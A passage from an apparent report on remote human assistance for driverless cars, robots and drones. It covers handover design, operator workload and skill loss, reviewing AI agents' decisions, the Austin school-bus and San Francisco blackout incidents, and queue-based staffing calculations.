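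The message can also state what the vehicle will do after each answer. The Waymo operator who wrongly answered "no" about the school bus might have looked again if the message had stated that the car would pass the bus after that answer. KnowNo's list of remaining options makes a question quick to answer but can steer the operator towards a wrong option, so the list should always include "none of these".

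An urgency score helps to put cases in order, but operators need an actual deadline to know whether they can look at a second camera before they answer.

### Taking control and giving it back

Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested a complete handover on two real robots. One robot used its arm to pick up rubbish in a mock home and put it in a box on the other, which carried it away. The language model o3 planned the work and chose whether to retry a failed action or request help. In one request, the system told the operator that the robot could not find the object and asked the operator to grasp it instead. The request included both the problem and the help needed, but the paper describes no deadline and no rule for an unanswered request.

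The planner pauses while the operator controls the robot. Afterwards, the operator reports the result in ordinary language, for example that the arm picked up a towel and placed it on the carrier. The model adds this to its record of the situation and makes a new plan. Without the report, it might send the arm to look for a towel that is already in the box.

Twelve people tried three versions in 25-minute sessions, with six pieces of rubbish in each. They collected an average of 2.7 pieces when they controlled the robots throughout and 1.6 when they helped only on request. The robots collected none by themselves and often repeated the same search, sometimes because they had dropped an object without detecting it.

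Help on request was clearly better than no help in this test. The gap between 2.7 and 1.6 was not statistically significant, but with twelve people a real difference could easily go undetected. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the versions either. Everyone tried the versions in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results. No version had operators help without sending a report, so the study can't show how much the report contributed.

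In one session, an operator picked up a piece of crumpled paper that the robot had failed to detect and put it in the box. That completed the requested work, but the operator then tried to return the arm to its starting posture, and the two robots collided. A handover should therefore specify where the operator's part ends and what state to leave the machine in. Software with collision checks could often return an arm to a known posture instead.

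The operator's report can also be wrong or incomplete. An operator might mention the paper but forget that the carrier has moved. Before the robot continues, the agent should compare the report with a new image and new position readings, and ask the operator again if they don't match.

Some participants typed instructions when they needed to take control instead, and Hasegawa and colleagues think this is one reason the harder objects went badly. A request that states what kind of help is needed, as in Yuan and colleagues' system, might prevent some of that confusion.

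### What the machine does while it waits

For many machines, the standard answer is to stop. A minimal risk condition reduces the chance that a vehicle will hit something, but it assumes that everyone else can work around a stationary vehicle. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of cases where that was not true:

- In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in traffic lanes in San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.
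- During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.
- In 2025, a food-delivery robot blocked a fire engine in Hollywood.
- The car that a police officer moved during the 2026 shooting in Austin had stopped in the way of an emergency medical vehicle.

These incidents show that a stop can be safe for the vehicle and dangerous for someone else, but because they were selected, they don't show how often stopping does harm. Tandon and colleagues want vehicles to understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and other people in charge of a scene. That would help when such a person is present, but a supervising agent also needs a plan for streets where nobody is directing traffic.

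The best time to choose a waiting place is before or during the call. If the path is clear, a car can reach the kerb or a side street, and a delivery robot can leave a crossing. An arm can hold still if its grip is secure, but it may need to put down an object that is slipping. A drone can hover only while it has enough battery left to land. The machine's own controller must check and carry out these movements, as Sinha and colleagues' drone controller did when it kept its ways out open while a slow model was working. An operator may take much longer to answer than the model, so a way out that stays open for 20 seconds may not be enough.

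Waiting also changes the cost rule. Suppose a stopped car causes $2 of delay per minute and the operator takes five minutes to answer. The call now costs $10.50 instead of $0.50, and the threshold for a $200 mistake rises from 0.25% to 5.25%. Agents that applied the rule mechanically would take more risks whenever the control room was busy. Moving the car out of the way first removes most of the waiting cost, so the agent can keep the stricter threshold.

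If the deadline passes without an answer, the agent must never treat silence as approval. An agent that asked whether a school bus was signalling has no more information after a minute without a reply, and as with any other failure, the lack of a reply gives it no new powers. It can send the case to a second operator, call a roadside crew or cancel the task, while the machine stays in the safest place it can reach. Waiting indefinitely for the first operator is a poor default, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

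Sometimes the obstacle moves away before anyone answers. The agent should then withdraw the request, so that no operator spends time on a robot that is already moving.

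## How the remaining work changes for operators

An agent that settles or withdraws routine requests leaves operators with fewer cases, mostly by removing easy ones. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same effect in chemical plants and cockpits, where designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The remaining tasks are harder, and the operator is less prepared for them without the easy work that kept skills and knowledge fresh.

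### What is left after the easy cases go

Suppose an operator handles 200 easy cases a shift at 30 seconds each and 20 hard ones at five minutes each, for a total of 200 minutes of casework. If an agent takes over 180 of the easy cases, casework falls to 110 minutes, and hard cases make up 91% of it instead of half. If the company then halves the number of operators, each remaining operator has 220 minutes of casework a shift and handles 40 hard cases instead of 20.

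Hard cases don't become rarer for the operator in this example. They would only if the agent learned to settle some of them too, and the operator would then face problems that are both difficult and unfamiliar.

Experiments on supervisory control, in which a person oversees an automatic system and steps in when needed, only partly support Bainbridge. She cites Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer help made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. Help therefore seems most useful to people who already have too much to do.

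A newer experiment is consistent with this. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, had one person at a time supervise six simulated drones searching a town for missing people. Software built with conventional machine learning, not a language model, suggested up to three next actions. Participants ran 20-minute missions with and without the advice, and the human-drone teams did significantly better with it. But the operator still handled every case, so the experiment tested advice to a busy person and provides little evidence about operators whose easy cases have been taken over by software.

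### Waiting, switching and losing practice

Around 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on it for more than about half an hour. She wanted automatic alarms to do the monitoring instead. Where operators answer a queue of requests, automation already does it, but the problem remains for a fleet manager who scans a map of healthy vehicles, and for anyone who reads an agent's log in which 99 entries out of 100 are right. Making people record what they see doesn't solve it because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

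An alarm alerts a waiting operator to a problem but doesn't show what has been happening. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has answered 200 requests since morning probably knows that one street is closed and that low sun is interfering with the cameras, while one who has answered 20 may have to work this out during an emergency.

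Each case also requires the operator to switch to another machine. Barr and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with demanding control tasks worked well with two drones, but even experienced operators had trouble with three or more in complex settings. Switching between kinds of work also takes time. Ephrath and Young noted a delay when people moved from monitoring to controlling, even when they chose the moment themselves.

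An agent reduces how often operators switch between cases, but it takes over the easy cases first. Suppose an operator needs five seconds to get oriented in an easy case and a minute in a hard one. In the example with half the staff, each operator's cases fall from 220 to 80 a shift, but the time spent getting oriented rises from 37 minutes to 43.

Skill fades more slowly and is harder to see. Bainbridge observes that experienced process operators bring a plant to a new output level smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. In remote assistance, memory is the greater worry, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. A control room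 that adds an agent this year still has operators with that manual experience, but its next recruits won't have it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision needs. It is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of the research it draws on is only distantly related to robots, such as early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. A fleet's managers would have to measure how fast their remote operators' skills decline, by testing them on the same kinds of stored cases before the agent starts and every few months afterwards.

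### Too much trust in a suggested answer

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it, an effect known as anchoring. A supervising agent usually adds an explanation, which ought to help the operator spot a bad suggestion. The evidence from experiments with language models is mixed on whether this works.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, recruited 320 people online. Each made 20 judgements about either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a pupil passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right about 67% to 76% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also read explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

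The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy and didn't clearly change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. But people followed the model significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came when the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down. Timing started only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the measured times leave out most of the reading, which a control room would have to count as handling time.

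*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking fewer follow-up questions would matter in a control room, where they are one of the few ways for operators to discover that a summary has left something out.

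*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is the best evidence on the other side. It used reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, and a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%. Those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5%, well above the model, and were better at recovering from its errors. Explanations written by experts raised scores only to 55.5%.

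The tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, so the reader can catch a bad explanation. A list of facts about a pupil doesn't show whether the pupil passed, so the reader can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. An operator's case can be like either one, depending on whether the operator has the original photograph to check the agent's claim against. Without it, the operator is in the same position as Marusich's participants. *PaperTrail* (2026) likewise cites earlier work in which people relied less on wrong answers when given sources they could verify.

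None of these people was supervising machines, and the evidence from work closer to fleet supervision is limited. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models and found the research largely exploratory, with widely varying measures. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) compared people's workload ratings with and without an AI assistant in a simulated drone mission, but it had seven participants, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

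### Too little trust after false alarms

False alerts push people the other way, toward ignoring the system. In the earlier example of a fleet with 1,098 alerts an hour, only 18 were real, so an operator who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time. Each false alert reinforces the habit of dismissing them, so operators can learn to ignore the system from experience alone, without any bias.

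In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered multiple-choice questions with help from a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and rated their trust in it as they went. The rate of under-reliance (failing to use good advice) was 65.1% when trust was low, and the rate of over-reliance (following bad advice) was 56.4% when trust was high. These rates fell to 44.4% and 42.4% when the assistant gave reasons for its answer at low trust and reasons against it at high trust, so both errors remained common. The study had 30 people in each condition and didn't include false alarms, so it is only indirect evidence about control rooms.

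Reducing false alerts would be better than making alerts more persuasive. The drones in Barr's experiment used two confidence thresholds, partly because image software in such searches mistakes rocks and tree limbs for people. Above the higher threshold, the drone stopped and waited for the operator. Between the two, it took a closer look, and the alert expired unless the second look raised the software's confidence. A busy operator could therefore ignore a doubtful detection without leaving a drone idle. A supervising agent could treat a possible obstruction the same way if missing one would do little harm.

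### The school bus in Austin

The Austin school-bus incident is the most instructive public case of a remote answer going wrong, though it involved no language-model agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, the bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

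An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on its right. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

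On 12 January the car correctly stopped and requested help, but a person's answer led it to set off too early, which a recent software update was meant to prevent. Waymo had filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles a month earlier. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. According to the filing, all the affected vehicles had received the update.

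The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, so blaming fatigue, haste or a poor picture would be premature. Whatever the cause, the wording of the question is a weakness because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" is the right answer if either part is false, so an operator who doubts the first may never look closely at the second, and the software cannot determine which part the answer was about. "Are any red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" would each take a second or two to answer and would be harder to misunderstand. The operator may also have inferred from the four cars that had already gone past that the bus was not loading, though nothing published so far shows what the operator noticed.

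*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists what has to go right when a car meets a situation its training didn't cover. The car must recognise the problem, reduce the risk and call for help over a reliable link. A skilled person must be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act. In Austin the car did its part by stopping and asking for help, but everything after that depended on how one person interpreted the scene.

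Waymo defends its overall record. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the events in question involved a collision, and that the company is confident its cars do better than human drivers. That may be true, but small error rates matter across so many encounters. If 1,000 encounters a week led to this question and operators answered it correctly 99.9% of the time, about one car a week would still pass a bus that was loading children. The regulator remains unsatisfied, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

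A fleet that sorted requests by handling time would put the question of whether a car should keep waiting behind a school bus among the easiest, alongside checking whether a seat is clean, because both take a glance at a picture and a one-word answer. An agent could draft the answer in a second, and an operator who had just approved fifty correct drafts would probably approve this one even if it were wrong. It is safer to sort requests by what the machine will do if the answer is wrong. An agent could then have permission to keep a car waiting behind a school bus but no command to release it.

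### The work that the agent adds

Checking an agent's decisions is a new task for operators, and an unusual one because almost every decision they see is right. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise software agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. The equivalent shortcut for a fleet operator would be to accept the explanation "rerouted around a pallet" without opening the picture.

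Even reading the agent's messages competes with other work. In a pilot for the drone experiment, Barr and colleagues put the drones' alerts in one tab and the software's advice in another. Operators felt pressured to answer the alerts and often missed the advice. The researchers then put both in a single list, in different colours.

When the agent's summary of a case is wrong, the operator has to correct the record as well as help the robot, and a fleet should count that time as follow-up work. If the agent records a locked door as a pallet and nobody corrects the log, the mistake can mislead the next operator and distort the counts that managers use to decide what the agent may handle. The mistake can also recur through training. Mitchell's group warns of a loop in which careless approvals become feedback that trains the next version of a system.

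An operator who always receives a finished summary of events may answer faster at first but understand the robots less well later. Bainbridge noted research showing that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that it required no thought. Nobody has tested this with supervising agents, but a fleet could do so by having operators diagnose some stored faults without the summary.

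The rules an agent has learned or been given also need maintenance, because they go out of date when a warehouse moves its shelves or a city changes a junction. Someone has to approve new rules, retire old ones and notice when two conflict. This was a small job in the Chalmers simulation, with about 30 rules per run and three retirements in 200 layouts, but a working fleet has many sites that keep changing.

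The hardest part of maintenance is noticing faults that stay hidden because the agent works around them. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it until the problem is beyond control. Suppose a robot's failing sensor reports obstacles that don't exist. The agent orders a detour each time, and because the detours work, no operator is alerted until the sensor fails completely. A weekly list of each robot's recoveries would expose the fault, but operators need time to review it.

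### Keeping up practice

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators take manual control briefly in every shift. Sending operators a random sample of routine cases can do much the same in a fleet. In the opening example, returning 5% of the agent's 180 cases would give each operator nine more cases a shift, or four and a half minutes of work. If the agent also records what it would have done, these cases also show how often it and the operators disagree.

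More work could be returned to operators when the control room is quiet. Bainbridge describes an experiment by Chu and Rouse in which the computer took over decisions only when at least one other task was waiting if the person was controlling by hand, or at least three if an autopilot was on. Software should make that switch, because people may do the reverse. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let the computer do most of the work when there was little to do and overrode it much more often when they were busy.

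Operators need a simulator to practice handling rare cases. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach a system's basic behavior, and still pictures are enough for faults visible in a single view. Faults that develop over time need a moving simulation, and training quick reactions requires an accurate one. Photographs could therefore teach operators to read the signals on a school bus, while recognizing a robot that keeps reversing its heading would take a replay. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies for extreme situations instead of specific responses. These proposals are sensible, but they come from research on industrial plants, and their effect on remote operators has not been measured.

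She also noted that the systems that need human intervention least often may need the greatest investment in operator training. A company calculating the agent's savings should subtract the cost of the hours its operators spend practicing.

### Reviewing a sample

Checking every decision can use up all the time an agent saves, so most fleets would check a sample. What a sample can find depends on the kind of error. Suppose the agent settles 1,000 cases a day and gets ten wrong for unrelated reasons. A reviewer who checks a random 5% sees 50 cases, and the chance that they include even one of the ten is

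$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

At a minute a case, checking a random 50 of 1,000 decisions takes an operator 50 minutes a day, compared with nearly 17 hours to check them all. The sample has only a 5% chance of including any one error, but if a faulty rule causes 40 errors a day, the chance of seeing at least one is 87% after one day and 98% after two. Sampling is therefore good for finding bad rules but unlikely to stop a single dangerous mistake, so decisions that could hurt someone need a check before the machine acts, however few they are.

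The calculation is valid only if the reviewer recognises every error in the sample, and reviewers who rarely see errors may miss some. Supervisors can test this by adding a few old cases with known mistakes. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because operators then stop trusting it. Supervisors should be able to limit this loss of trust by telling reviewers about the practice in advance and identifying each planted case as soon as they have judged it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between duties to protect their attention. If Bainbridge's half-hour limit applies to reading logs, review sessions should be short.

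### Hiding the agent's answer until the operator has judged

Withholding the suggestion prevents the operator from anchoring on it. The published evidence is about a similar method. *PaperTrail* summarises an experiment in which removing a language model's direct answer made people rely less on wrong advice, but often slowed them down and did not reliably make them better at telling good advice from bad. Showing the answer after the operator has made a judgement might work better, because any disagreement between the two would then be visible.

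Having both an operator and an agent check can greatly reduce errors when their mistakes are independent. Suppose a bus's signals are active, and the car may proceed only if both report them as off. The operator wrongly does so in 1% of such cases and the agent in 5%. If neither sees the other's answer, the car wrongly proceeds in 0.05% of cases, or one in 2,000. The operator and agent disagree in about 6% of cases, which go to a second person. But if the operator sees the agent's answer first and accepts half of its mistakes, the car wrongly proceeds in 2.5% of cases, compared with 1% if the operator had worked alone.

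Real mistakes won't be fully independent, because a dark or blurred image can mislead both the person and the agent. The method also loses the time an agent could save on routine cases such as blocked aisles. For a question like the one in Austin, it adds very little work, because a person has to look at the picture anyway and the answer is one word.

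## Deciding how many operators are still needed

Practice sessions, reviews of the agent's decisions and second opinions all take operators' time. A company deciding how many operators to keep has to allow for that work as well as for the requests that still reach a person. People who discuss fleets publicly mostly leave this work out and compare fleets only by the ratio of vehicles to operators.

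### What the published ratios leave out

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 operators on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The ratio on the road was probably well below 43, because the fleet included cars that were charging or parked. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If a car in service averages 15 mph including stops, which is a guess, about 1,600 cars were out at a typical moment, or 23 per operator. At 10 mph, also a guess, there would have been 34 per operator.

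The ratio also doesn't show how busy the operators are or how many requests arrive per hour, a figure Waymo withholds. It leaves out Waymo's separate rider-support team, the incident managers on duty around the clock, the more than 100 specialists it can call on, and the crews who collect stranded cars.

The number of operators on duty is also much smaller than the number employed. May Mobility's operators take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and have just under seven active hours in a shift. On that schedule, staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people, before allowing for holidays and sickness, and staffing 70 seats takes about 340. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts on three or four days a week, which works out at four people per seat if breaks are ignored.

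Two Chinese companies, WeRide and Pony.ai, have given their own ratios. The figures in the table are second-hand, taken from Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish report on a newsletter that followed the companies' earnings calls.

| Fleet | Vehicles per operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 43 | Whole fleet divided by operators on duty, February 2026 |
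| WeRide | 40 | Company figure for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Figure at the time of the report |
| Pony.ai | 20 | Company figure |

WeRide's two figures differ more than tenfold, so the place and the maturity of the service matter at least as much as the technology. The operator's job may differ too, since Elektroniktidningen describes operators who also talk to passengers, a task Waymo gives to other staff.

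Waymo's ratio is already out of date. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October. With February's 70 operators, that would be about 60 cars per operator, but the staff has probably grown as well. Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio when they asked in March, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Operators per ride would be an unreliable substitute, because cars can get stuck while empty, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

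### Working out the wait

A company that knows its own request rate and handling time can directly calculate how many operators it needs, usually with Erlang C, a formula that call centres still use and that was developed for telephone exchanges. It assumes that requests arrive at random, handling times vary randomly around an average, and any free operator can take the next request.

Let λ be the number of requests per minute and h the average handling time in minutes. Their product, a = λh, is the load, which is the average number of operators busy at once. With c operators, where c must be greater than a, the chance that a request has to wait is

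$$P_{\text{wait}} = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the average wait, counting the requests that don't wait at all, is

$$W = \frac{P_{\text{wait}}\,h}{c-a}$$

Suppose 120 requests arrive an hour and each takes a minute. The load is 2. With four operators, 17% of requests have to wait and the average wait is about 5 seconds. Now suppose an agent removes 60% of the requests, and the remaining 48 an hour take a minute and a half each because the agent handles the easy ones. The load falls to 1.2, and three operators give an average wait of about 7 seconds. The table adds other staffing levels and a control room with ten times the traffic.

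| Requests an hour reaching people | Handling time | Load | Operators | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, no agent | 1 min | 2 | 4 | 50% | 5.2 s |
| 120, no agent | 1 min | 2 | 3 | 67% | 26.7 s |
| 48, with agent | 1.5 min | 1.2 | 3 | 40% | 7.1 s |
| 48, with agent | 1.5 min | 1.2 | 2 | 60% | 50.6 s |
| 1,200, no agent | 1 min | 20 | 24 | 83% | 4.5 s |
| 480, with agent | 1.5 min | 12 | 16 | 75% | 4.6 s |

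A 60% drop in requests therefore saves one operator in four. The work falls by only 40%, because the remaining cases take longer, and a small team needs spare capacity for moments when several requests coincide. A large team shares that spare capacity among more people, so the same agent saves it one operator in three.

The average wait across all requests also doesn't show the long waits. In the small control room, the average for requests that have to wait rises from 30 seconds to 50 after the change. There are 60% fewer requests, but the number that wait more than a minute falls only from about 2.8 to 2.0 an hour.

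Real control rooms often don't meet the formula's assumptions, and the differences mostly lengthen the wait. Waymo's software assigns a request only to an operator certified for that type, so a team of 16 may work as several smaller teams. Reviewing the agent's decisions can also lengthen the wait. If the three operators checked all 72 decisions each hour, at a minute a check, and the checks waited in the same queue as the cars' requests, the average wait would rise to well over a minute. Operators should therefore do checks in quiet periods and drop them when a car's request arrives.

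### The San Francisco blackout

Erlang C also assumes that requests arrive independently. A power cut, snowstorm or faulty software update breaks that assumption, because many machines then need help for the same reason.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Problems arose when cars requested an operator's confirmation before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it set up these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

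By Waymo's account, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but city records suggest the trouble started earlier. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it. The surge in confirmation requests began at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its ride service 55 minutes later. The suspension didn't clear the cars already on the street, and the city received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 pm.

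The total work was not enormous. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, that would have taken 58 hours of operator time, or 50 minutes for the 70 operators in the February headcount, though they also had other cities to look after. But the requests came in a spike, and a car waiting for its answer could hold up others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them might have required moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car's request separately.

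The second queue was at Waymo's hotline for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, and SFMTA says they spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. In June, dispatchers had already made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

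The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo logged 1,593 stops involving at most 829 cars, so SFCTA seems to count stops as cars when it refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Crews had to collect cars by hand in at least 63 cases.

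Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's delays during the power outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, given that most cars could cross a dark junction and the delay came from a confirmation step designed for a smaller fleet. The mayor made a similar complaint in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying that Waymo responded well once the city had told it about the problems but needed to be more proactive.

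Waymo has since added a way to mark a blacked-out area and an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dead signals, so that staff can act sooner. At the March hearing it described more training for hotline staff and a system for triaging problems. It declined to say when it would add enough capacity to answer faster.

### Why a daily average would have missed it

Suppose requests to the same small control room, with four operators and no agent, jump from 120 to 480 an hour for 55 minutes, the time between the start of Waymo's surge and its suspension of service. The operators can answer 240 an hour, so the queue grows by four cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 220 cars are waiting and a new request will take 55 minutes to reach the front. The average for the whole day is still only 134 requests an hour, from which Erlang C would predict an average wait of 8 seconds.

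An agent could make this better or worse, depending on whether it is allowed to answer the question that every car is asking.

| During the surge | Cars waiting after 55 minutes | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| Four operators, no agent | 220 | 55 min |
| Three operators, agent settles 60% of all requests | 66 | 33 min |
| Three operators, agent settles 60% of ordinary requests and none of the extra ones | 218 | 77 min |
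| Three operators, agent offline | 275 | 92 min |

The third row is the most likely case in a blackout. A wrong decision about whether a car may enter a junction with no working traffic lights could hurt someone, so an agent with sensibly limited powers would pass that decision to a person. If a company had cut a quarter of its operators because of the agent, about as many cars would be waiting as if it had never installed the agent, but a new request would wait 22 minutes longer.

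### What a supervising agent could usefully do

The agent would help most by detecting that hundreds of requests have one cause. It could then ask a manager one question, such as whether to mark the area as blacked out, instead of leaving operators to answer each car. It could stop sending empty cars into the area, which is easy to reverse. It could also work out which car has to move before the others can, and put it first in the queue. On the emergency hotline, it might record a blocked car's location so that a dispatcher doesn't have to stay on hold, although a person would still have to get the car moved.

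Much of this doesn't need a language model. Waymo's new alert responds to a jump in one type of request, and a simple counter can detect that. A language model would be more useful in an event such as an earthquake, where the requests look different but share a cause, though nobody has tested one in such an event.

The agent may also fail just when the fleet needs it. Waymo lost power at some of its own facilities during the blackout, so it began recalling cars at about 3 pm. If the mobile network goes down, neither the agent nor an operator can reach the cars, and each car has to find a safe place to stop on its own. If the agent depends on an outside company's model, that company may have an outage or limit how many calls it accepts per minute.

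An outage at the model provider would overload the large control room in the earlier table even on an ordinary day. That room cut its staff from 24 to 16 because of the agent. Without the agent, the load returns to 20, which is more than 16 people can handle. The queue then grows by four cars a minute and reaches 240 after an hour. The small control room, which saved fewer staff, is safer because its three operators can still carry a load of 2, with an average wait of about 27 seconds.

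To keep up without the agent, the large control room would need at least 21 operators, and with 21 the average wait would be about 46 seconds. That would reduce the saving from eight posts to three. A cheaper plan is to put fewer vehicles on the road during an outage, as Zoox says it does when its operators are too busy. If requests fall in proportion to vehicles, withdrawing 35% of the vehicles would cut the average wait with 16 operators to about 7 seconds. But a fleet can take a long time to get off the street, as happened in San Francisco, so the company would also need people on call for the first hour. It could also run a small set of fixed rules on its own computers to resolve the most common requests when the model is unavailable.

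### MITRE's guidance on staffing

Rudin and colleagues advise each control centre to set and test its own ratio for every role, including rider support, rather than look for one correct ratio. They describe two ways to do this.

The first starts from the individual operator. The centre breaks the work into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech demands, measures the share of time an operator is overloaded, and reduces the number of vehicles until that share is acceptable. The acceptable share depends on the risk of an overloaded operator making a mistake.

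In the second approach, the centre raises the number of vehicles per operator in steps until failures appear, then settles near that limit. This avoids much of the measurement, but it is risky for a road fleet. A few months of normal weather would probably include no citywide power cut, so the limit would look much higher than it is. The tests would need simulated surges and some runs with the agent switched off.

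MITRE's best evidence that staffing ratios matter comes from hospitals. One study compared staffing levels from four to eight patients per nurse and found that eight cost the least but had the highest death rate. In intensive care, survival dropped significantly once a nursing workload score exceeded 52 points. Helping stopped cars is different from caring for patients, but the comparison supports measuring outcomes as well as cost before assigning more cars to each operator.

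How the centre assigns work also affects the ratio. If each operator has a fixed group of vehicles, the company needs more staff as the fleet grows, and operators may lose concentration when little happens. A shared queue needs fewer people but gives each vehicle less active oversight. Rudin and colleagues suggest covering peaks with floating staff trained for several roles, as some hospitals do with nurses. Operators who know only one city's streets are harder to move, so local staff should brief anyone who comes in to help.

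### Rules on ratios and people on call

Some regulators limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. China's Ministry of Transport, in trial guidelines issued in December 2023, required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. WeRide's 40 vehicles per operator and Pony.ai's 20 far exceed that ratio, so the companies may be counting staff who do a different job, or local permits may allow more. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules for small drones bar a person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver.

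Other rules require a person without first setting a ratio. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a human who can switch a vehicle off and approve manoeuvres for it. European Union rules require operators of riskier drone flights to get authorisation based on a risk assessment. Rudin and colleagues report that in the United States, an operator of commercial drones that need airworthiness approval proposes its own ratio of aircraft to pilots and must show in flight tests that it works across 13 categories, including weather and route complexity. If the tests produce no failures, the operator may fly at that ratio.

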